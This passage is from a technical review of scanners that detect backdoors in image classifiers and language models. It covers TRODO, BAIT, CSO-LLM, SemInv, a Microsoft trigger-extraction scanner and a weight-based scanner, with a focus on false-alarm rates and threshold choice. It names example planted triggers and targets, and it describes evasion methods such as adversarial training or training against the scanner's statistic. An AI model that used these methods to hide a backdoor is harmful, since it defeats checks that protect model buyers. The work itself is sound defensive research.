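| 5 | 45% | TABOR, revised version |
| 6 | 39% | |
| 17 | 16% | EX-RAY on ImageNet |
| 60 | 4.9% | BAN |
| 299 | 1.0% | |

A test needs 59 clean models with no false alarms to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. If one model raises a false alarm, the test needs 93 models in total. EX-RAY's 19 false alarms on 552 clean models put its rate between about 2% and 5%, which is much more informative than no false alarms on 17 models. These limits apply only to clean models like those in the test. BAN's 60 models, for instance, all classify small images into the same ten categories.

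Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, calculate what a small test can show about both missed backdoors and false alarms. In the semantic backdoors they study, the trigger is a natural image from outside the task rather than an added pattern. One of their models, for example, learned to classify pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. Most of their tests use 14 clean and 14 infected models.

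Youden's J measures a scanner's performance as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for one that guesses. A scanner that judges all 28 models correctly has a measured J of 1, a result that guessing would produce only about four times in a billion. But its true J could be as low as 0.80, because a scanner with that J, which is right 90% of the time, would still judge all 28 models correctly about one time in twenty. Based on the 14 clean models alone, the false alarm rate could be as high as 19%.

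A scanner that judges 19 of the 28 models correctly has a J of 0.36. This is significantly better than guessing at the 5% level, but the true J could be as low as 0.01, so statistical significance is very weak evidence that a scanner works well.

### TRODO's comparison of scanners

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger and more varied comparison. It introduces TRODO, a scanner that tests how a model responds to images that belong to none of its classes, without trying to recover a trigger.

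A clean model should not give any class a high probability for such an image. With ten classes, the highest may be only a little above 10%. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that training on a trigger leaves blind spots in an infected model, where it gives a class high probability even though the image is unlike any of its classes. A small change to an unfamiliar image can then move it into a blind spot.

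TRODO first makes unfamiliar images by warping, rotating and cutting up a few clean ones. If it has no clean images, it distorts pictures from the public Tiny ImageNet collection in the same way. For each picture, it records the model's highest class probability, then changes the pixels slightly in ten gradient steps to raise that probability as far as it can. The score is the average rise. A model whose probability typically rises from 0.12 to 0.80 looks much more suspicious than one whose probability rises from 0.12 to 0.40.

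The comparison covers five image datasets and eight kinds of attack, including patches, faint overlays, warping and colour changes. For each dataset, Mirzaei and colleagues tested 160 clean models and 20 infected ones per attack, first with a single target class and then with an all-to-all attack. They repeated everything with adversarially trained models, and the second accuracy column shows those results. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

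| Scanner | Single target | Single target, adversarial training | All-to-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 55% | 47% | 23% |
| TABOR | 60% | 47% | 46% |
| ABS | 63% | 63% | 30% |
| K-Arm | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| UMD | 75% | 58% | 76% |
| MM-BD | 79% | 62% | 49% |
| TRODO | 91% | 87% | 88% |

(The paper gives 49% for *Neural Cleanse* in the second column, but its five results average 47%.)

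Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of MM-BD and UMD by 17 percentage points each, but TRODO's by only 3. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that this training protects a model against small changes to familiar images but does little for unfamiliar ones, so the blind spots remain. An attacker who wants to avoid most of these scanners could therefore add adversarial training.

### Why the older scanners did so badly

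*Neural Cleanse* and TABOR did little better on single-target attacks than a scanner that never raises an alarm, which would score 50% in this comparison. In their original papers, they found all or nearly all of the infected models. The choice of attacks partly explains the difference. A scanner that found every model with a patch, missed the other seven kinds of attack and raised 5% false alarms would be 54% accurate, close to the result for *Neural Cleanse*. The all-to-all attacks also leave no uninfected class for comparison.

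The results also depend on the thresholds. Mirzaei and colleagues aimed for a 5% false alarm rate with most of the older scanners. If ABS had that rate, its 63% accuracy would mean it found only 31% of the infected models. In its original tests it usually found over 90%, though mostly with simpler triggers and a threshold that suited them.

However, the scanners cannot all have kept false alarms to 5%. *Neural Cleanse* was right on 23% of the models in the all-to-all test, half of which were clean, so it must have flagged at least 54% of the clean ones, even if it missed every infected model. ABS likewise must have flagged at least 39%. Either these scanners work very badly on ordinary clean models or they were set up incorrectly, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well a properly adjusted version works.

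Accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between false alarms and missed backdoors. TRODO's 91% accuracy means its false alarm rate and its miss rate add up to about 19%. If the two rates are equal and 1% of models are infected, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

TRODO's lead nearly disappears on the TrojAI models. It was 78%, 77% and 83% accurate in rounds 2, 3 and 4, compared with 76%, 79% and 82% for K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues. TRODO had beaten K-Arm by 26 percentage points in the other test. In round 11, TRODO was only 61% accurate. Its clearest advantage in these rounds was speed. In round 2 it took under two minutes per model, while K-Arm took 29. The ranking of scanners evidently depends heavily on who builds the test models.

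### Thresholds set on known clean models

TRODO needs a threshold for its score, and this threshold cannot be derived from the model under test. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore train a clean model on Tiny ImageNet and score it on 50 distorted pictures. They fit a normal distribution to the resulting scores and set the threshold so that the largest of 50 scores drawn from that distribution would fall below it with 95% probability.

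This shows how much the score varies between pictures in one clean model, but the false alarm rate depends on how much the score varies between clean models. A threshold that suits the one model Mirzaei and colleagues trained may be too low for another. They also acknowledge that each network design needs its own clean model and settings.

TRODO's results depend heavily on these choices. When other image collections replaced Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on models that read handwritten digits ranged from 71% to 95%. Another setting determines how far the small changes must raise the clean model's confidence, and varying it moved accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 77% and 91%. The chosen value gave the best result on four of the five sets of images. If those results influenced the choice, accuracy on new models would be somewhat lower.

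A more direct approach is to score many clean models and set the threshold just above the highest result. With 59 models, a user can be 95% confident that at most 5% of similar clean models will exceed the threshold. This works for any score and, unlike the significance tests, does not assume a normal or Gamma distribution.

If a clean model does the same job as a suspicious one equally well, there is a strong argument for using it instead of scanning the suspicious one. The argument is weaker if the clean model does a different job. For example, the model that Mirzaei and colleagues train on Tiny ImageNet cannot replace a purchased face-recognition model. But the less the clean models resemble the purchased one, the less reason there is to trust the threshold. The argument also matters less to someone who scans thousands of models and can use the same threshold for many of them.

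Berta and colleagues describe a case where the objection does not apply. A consumer protection authority wants to know whether a company that trains models for customers secretly adds backdoors. The authority poses as a customer and orders a model, specifying the data and the training method. It never intends to use the model, so the test is useful even if the authority has clean models of its own.

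The authority first trains several clean and infected models. It then compares the outputs of the company's model with those of each clean model on a set of images, and takes the median difference as the score. It sets the threshold at the value that gives the highest J on its own models. Preparing the test takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret.

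The most varied test used 25 clean and 25 infected models, some of which Berta and colleagues had trained to evade detection. The method reached a J of 0.68 when the authority had 28 models of its own and 0.72 when it had 180. K-Arm had a J of 0 and EX-RAY was between −0.04 and 0.08, so both did about as well as guessing. Both look for triggers that a search can recover from the model, and these backdoors have no fixed pattern to find.

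The authority's test can also raise false alarms, because things other than a backdoor can make a model different. For example, a model could exceed the threshold because the company trained it for less time than agreed to save money. Berta and colleagues point out that shortened training also harms customers, so detecting it is not necessarily a fault, but the authority could not accuse the company of planting a backdoor from the score alone.

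## Scoring candidate triggers in language models

An image scanner can search for a trigger by changing pixel values in small steps, then compare the results across the model's classes. Both are harder with text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gradient descent cannot move in small steps from one token to another. There are also too many combinations to try, since *CSO-LLM* counts more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

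A road-sign classifier has 43 possible targets, but an attacker can make a language model produce any sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and target together. On a model whose real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1, four search methods all ended at a loss of about 4.5. Without a list of classes, the scanner also has no set of per-class scores from which to take a median.

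Finally, many ordinary words legitimately push a model towards an answer. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative film review should make the model more likely to answer "positive". Li, Yang and colleagues argue in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) that such a word is not really an attack, but that a scanner searching for effective triggers will find it first.

### Testing a trigger under different conditions

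*Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SemInv, a scanner that avoids the problem of open-ended outputs by scanning models that have a fixed list of labels. Xie and colleagues tested it on TrojAI rounds 6 to 8, whose models judge sentiment, recognise names or find answers in a text.

SemInv represents each token of a five-token trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary so that it can adjust the weights by gradient descent. A second language model measures how natural the text sounds, and the search penalises triggers that make the text less fluent. In one infected model, "marven" was the most effective word, but the penalty led the search to "tale", the planted trigger.

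Because clean models can have effective triggers too, SemInv varies the trigger's position in the text, the text's true label, and the trigger's length. Attackers often train a trigger to work only in one position or on one label, so Xie and colleagues expect these changes to affect planted and accidental triggers differently.

For each test text, the scanner records the largest difference in attack success between two settings of the same condition. It then applies the MAD test to these differences and flags the model if any anomaly index is above 1.96.

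Xie and colleagues state that this threshold keeps false alarms below 5% for normally distributed data. That is true for a single value, but SemInv tests 20 texts at once, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% if the values were independent. The test also compares a candidate's results only with each other, not with results from a clean model or uninfected class, so it measures how unevenly the trigger works across texts.

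Choosing the conditions did require models already known to be clean or infected. Xie and colleagues compared 25 of each and kept the conditions that separated the two groups by more than 0.3. SemInv was 94.2% accurate on the round 6 test set, but they do not report false alarms separately. If half of the test models were clean, the false alarm rate could be between 0% and about 12%.

### Excluding words that suggest the answer

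Li and colleagues also treat the language model as a classifier, in this case one that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". They score a candidate trigger z by its margin, which is the average of

p(t | x + z) − p(s | x + z)

over clean reviews x whose correct answer s is not the target t. A high margin means that the trigger makes the model confident in the wrong answer.

*CSO-LLM*, a later paper from the same group, shows why the margin alone is not enough. One infected model had the trigger "Tell me seriously" and the target "positive". Among about 30,000 single tokens, "Effective" had the highest margin for "positive", while "seriously" ranked 830th. The token "bland" had a higher margin for the other answer than any token had for "positive", so the scanner would have picked the wrong target.

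Li and colleagues remove such words in two steps. They first run the original model, before fine-tuning, on each token and exclude those for which it gives "positive" a probability above 80% or "negative" a probability above 65%. This removes about 3,000 tokens per answer. The search then penalises candidates that produce internal activations similar to those from clean reviews with the target answer.

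The second step matters because the first misses some words. Words of praise in other languages passed the filter, as did "eficiency", a token the model produces when it splits "deficiency".

The search ranks the remaining tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time up to a length of three. For each answer, the scanner then calculates the average margin of the five best candidates and the share of reviews they flip. Li and colleagues tested five clean and five infected models. Each model had two possible answers, so the plot had 20 points, and the five real targets were clearly separate from the other 15.

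They did not set a threshold before looking at the plot, so the result does not give a false alarm rate, and five clean models would be too few to estimate one anyway.

### Penalising a shift towards the target class

*CSO-LLM* changes the penalty so that it measures what a trigger does to a text. Let φ(x) be the model's internal activations for a clean text x from another class, and let x′ be a clean text from the target class. The penalty is the average of

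cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

over pairs of texts. The first difference is the shift that the trigger causes, and the second is the shift from a negative review to a positive one. A word like "magnificent" should push the activations in roughly that second direction, while a planted trigger can reach the same answer another way.

The search minimises the negative margin plus λ times the penalty. With λ at 50, the scores of the two words are

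- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

so "seriously" rises from 830th place to second and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th.

The penalty affects only the search. The scanner judges the model by the margins of the candidates it found. If there are at least five classes, it computes an order-statistic p-value and applies a threshold of 0.05. With fewer classes, there are too few margins to fit a null distribution, so it flags the model if the largest margin is above 0.9.

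The two test tasks were sorting questions into seven topics and judging film reviews. Each task had ten clean models of each of four types. One version of the scanner searches over real tokens, and a faster version searches over the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The table shows the total number of false alarms.

| Search | Seven topics (p-value) | Two review labels (fixed threshold) |
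| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, no penalty | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Tokens, with penalty | 2 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Vectors, with penalty | 6 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The scanner is useless without the penalty, because words that naturally suggest an answer give nearly every clean model a large margin. With the penalty, the token search matched the intended 5% false alarm rate on the seven topics, but the vector search reached 15%, which would happen only about one time in 70 if its true rate were 5%. A null distribution fitted to six margins is probably too rough, as with MM-BD on ten classes.

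The token search found 93% of the infected models and the vector search 86%. However, the token search took more than 23 hours for one small model, compared with 20 minutes for the vector search.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 depends on models already known to be clean or infected. *CSO-LLM* supports it with a plot of ten clean and ten infected models, all of one type and on the same review task as the tests. For another task, the gap between the two groups may fall at a different score.

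The scanner chooses λ and the internal layer by testing settings on copies of the suspect model. It fine-tunes ten copies on clean data, adds a known backdoor to ten others, and looks for settings that detect the known backdoor while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean copies. This requires no outside clean model, but if the suspect model is infected, its "clean" copies may still contain the attacker's backdoor. The procedure would then count correct alarms as false and could favour settings that miss the attacker's backdoor.

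An attacker can also use the target class's own features as the trigger. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version of the scanner detected any of the ten infected models. But the attack was less precise, because other words of praise also flipped the answer, with a median success rate of 42%.

### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT scans models that generate free text, and it searches for the attacker's target sentence rather than the trigger. Language models generate each token based on the text so far, so a model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns which token follows which in that sentence. Shen and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that an infected model given the first token of the target sentence will tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect, which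 they call "sequence lock".

Suppose the target sentence begins with "Click". BAIT adds "Click" as the first word of the answer to 20 unrelated prompts. A clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about cooking, while the infected model writes the same sentence each time. Because the first token is unknown in a real scan, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary.

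At each step, the scanner averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and usually adds the most likely token. The score of a sequence a₁, …, aₘ is

Q = average over t of P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

with P also averaged over the prompts. The scanner flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to choose the right token. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer that scored 0.37. When several tokens have probabilities this close, BAIT compares their continuations one token ahead. The best continuation after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target. If the probabilities are spread over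 many tokens, BAIT stops extending that sequence.

In the main tests on models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned, BAIT flagged 1 of 55 clean models and missed 1 of 55 infected ones. The actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The clean models came from four model families and varied in training length, so the result is more informative than one from 55 nearly identical models would be.

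BAIT has no reference set, so one threshold has to work for every model. In a smaller test of four other attacks, the infected models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and their clean counterparts between 0.23 and 0.57. A threshold of 0.95 would have missed all four infected models, while 0.6 would have classified all eight models correctly. But lowering the threshold could cause more false alarms, since at least one clean model in the main tests scored above 0.9.

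A stock phrase could also score highly even if no one has attacked the model. One of the planted targets was "Sorry, I cannot help you", which resembles how many clean models refuse requests. A high score shows that a sentence is unusually fixed, but someone still has to decide whether it is malicious.

BAIT also assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one particular sentence. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on ten wordings of the same propaganda, the score fell to 0.835 and the scanner missed the backdoor, although the backdoor worked only 54% of the time. With twice as much poisoned data, the backdoor worked 92% of the time and the score rose to 0.949.

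### Recovering triggers from leaked training text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts candidate triggers from training data the model has memorized. A chat model given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message will often write out examples it was trained on. Infected models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often including the complete trigger.

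The scanner generates 510 such texts with different sampling settings and looks for strings that recur. It cuts these into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each in front of simple questions. The score is a weighted sum of three measurements, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

- how strongly the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, because infected models handle the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
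- the entropy of the model's output, because a trigger narrows what the model is likely to write;
- the log-probability of the model's usual answer, because a trigger replaces it.

The scanner uses this score only to rank the candidates, then compares the model's behaviour with and without each of the ten best. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it measures how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions are to each other, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

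The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. Taking candidates from leaked text should help prevent false alarms, because the scanner never tests the many unusual strings that might affect a clean model by accident. But the scanner also misses a backdoor if its trigger does not leak clearly enough.

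The rule for insecure code is less convincing. An increase from 2 to 5 insecure programs in 100 would count as much as one from 30 to 75, although the first could easily be due to chance. In one infected model, the successful candidate did not resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the candidate as a loose variant of that trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. But it could also be a natural trigger, and in a clean model the same result would be a false alarm.

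They also ran BAIT on their models, and it detected fewer backdoors than their own scanner. BAIT often scored other strings higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious sentences. Needing this second model reduces BAIT's advantage of not having to know what the attacker wants.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that never runs the suspect model. The scanner needs the suspect's base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it.

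The test models answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the infected models, a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user's suggestion. Khilar also trained each model on similar prefixes that had no effect, so a scanner could not succeed just by detecting that the model had learned an unusual prefix.

The scanner subtracts the weights of one clean model, the reference, from those of the suspect. For a weight matrix W, the difference is ΔW. It then calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

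σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector that represents the token at the layer's input. The scanner measures x(k) in the base model, using five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". The average covers the matrices that receive the layer's input. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a token, σ should be large for that token.

The raw value is almost useless, because some tokens have a high σ after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore calculates σ for every pair of clean models and standardises the suspect's value for each token:

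z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. Five clean models give ten pairs. Suppose one token has a σ of 9 and a clean mean of 9, while another has a σ of 5, a clean mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a z of 0 and the second a z of 5, although its raw value is smaller.

The scanner examines two groups of matrices in each of five early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then names the trigger by reporting the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. In tests on two small language models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2, it named a correct part of the trigger in all 14 models infected with ordinary backdoors.

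### False alarms after a change in learning rate

The scanner flags a model as infected if the highest z of any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the largest such value among a separate set of clean models, none of which served as the reference or contributed to the means and standard deviations. At first, this method raised no false alarms and missed no backdoors.

Khilar then tested clean models trained with a different recipe, and the scanner flagged two of six, with scores of 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The earlier false alarm rate was correct for the models used to measure it, but those had all been trained with the same recipe.

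A likely explanation is that a lower learning rate leaves the weights closer to the base model, so when the scanner subtracts the reference, the difference consists mostly of the reference model's changes. In the clean pairs used to estimate μ and s, both models changed by about the same amount, so those pairs do not show what is normal when one model changed much less than the other.

Khilar corrects for this by rescaling the changes before subtracting. For each group of matrices, the scanner measures how far the model has moved from the base, then scales that change to the median size for clean models. If the median is 8 and the suspect's change has a size of 2, the scanner multiplies the change by 4. With this correction, the scanner flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every infected model in the same run. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell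 from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

The correction fixed these two errors, but Khilar developed it after seeing them, and six clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is now low. The correction adjusts only the size of the changes, while a different dataset or training method could also alter their direction. Customers often do not know how a supplier trained its model, so they cannot tell whether the clean models are a fair comparison.

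The same concern applies to the other scanners. In *CSO-LLM*, for example, the clean models of each type shared their training settings and differed mainly in the random sample of data. The false alarm rate measured on them may not hold for a model trained differently.

How much room there is for error depends on how far the infected models score above the threshold:

| Base model | Lowest infected score, relative to threshold | Highest infected score |
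| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1.96 | 6.95 |
| Qwen | 1.34 | 4.52 |

Khilar developed most of the method on SmolLM2, where the margins are widest. The margins are narrower on GPT-2 and narrowest on Qwen, whose threshold comes from a single clean model. If the scanner sets its threshold at the highest score of n clean models, the next similar clean model has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. That chance is one half with one clean model, and reducing it to 5% requires 19.

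Khilar reports no false alarms on Qwen, but the clean model used to set the threshold is not evidence of this, because it cannot exceed its own score. A second clean model that scored 1.4 times as high as the first might have raised the threshold enough to hide a backdoor. A difference of that size is plausible, because the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in the network differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0.

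Attackers who know how the scanner works can evade it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the backdoor still worked every time, but the scanner no longer identified the trigger. In one Qwen model, by contrast, the scanner still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The weights can therefore contain evidence of tampering even if the trigger no longer works.

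All these tests used one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also kept the table of token vectors fixed during training, so the results may not carry over to models whose training changes that table.

### What each scanner requires

The table compares what a user must have or know. The known clean models include those the researchers used to choose settings, because someone has to repeat that step if the settings do not suit a new model.

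| Scanner | Clean inputs | Base model | Known clean models | Knowledge of the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemInv | 20 texts | No | 25, to choose conditions | List of labels |
| Li and colleagues | 50 texts per class | Yes, to exclude words | 5, to see the separation | List of answers |
| *CSO-LLM* | 50 texts | No | 10, to support the fixed threshold | List of answers |
| BAIT | 20 prompts | No | None to run it | Must be a fixed sentence |
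| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 27 simple questions for fixed sentences | No | None to run it | Type of harmful behaviour |
| Khilar | None from the task | Yes | At least 7 | None |

Khilar's scanner needs five clean models to estimate what is normal, one as the reference and at least one for the threshold. The clean models do not have to perform the same task as the suspect model.

The last column matters most for models that write free text. Bullwinkel and colleagues can find a trigger without knowing the attacker's aim, but their final test needs a way to measure the resulting behaviour. They provide one measure for fixed sentences and one for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model give subtly biased advice would need another measure. *ICLScan*, which runs the model only through its public interface, requires more knowledge. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it detected none of the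 models that produced a fixed sentence unless it was given the full harmful output, and even then it found fewer than their scanner did.

The choice of scanner also depends on access to the model. SemInv needs gradients, and Khilar's scanner needs the weights. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can scan a model offered through an API. Shen and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Although the API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT gave all three models scores above 0.99. Three clean models scored well below the threshold.
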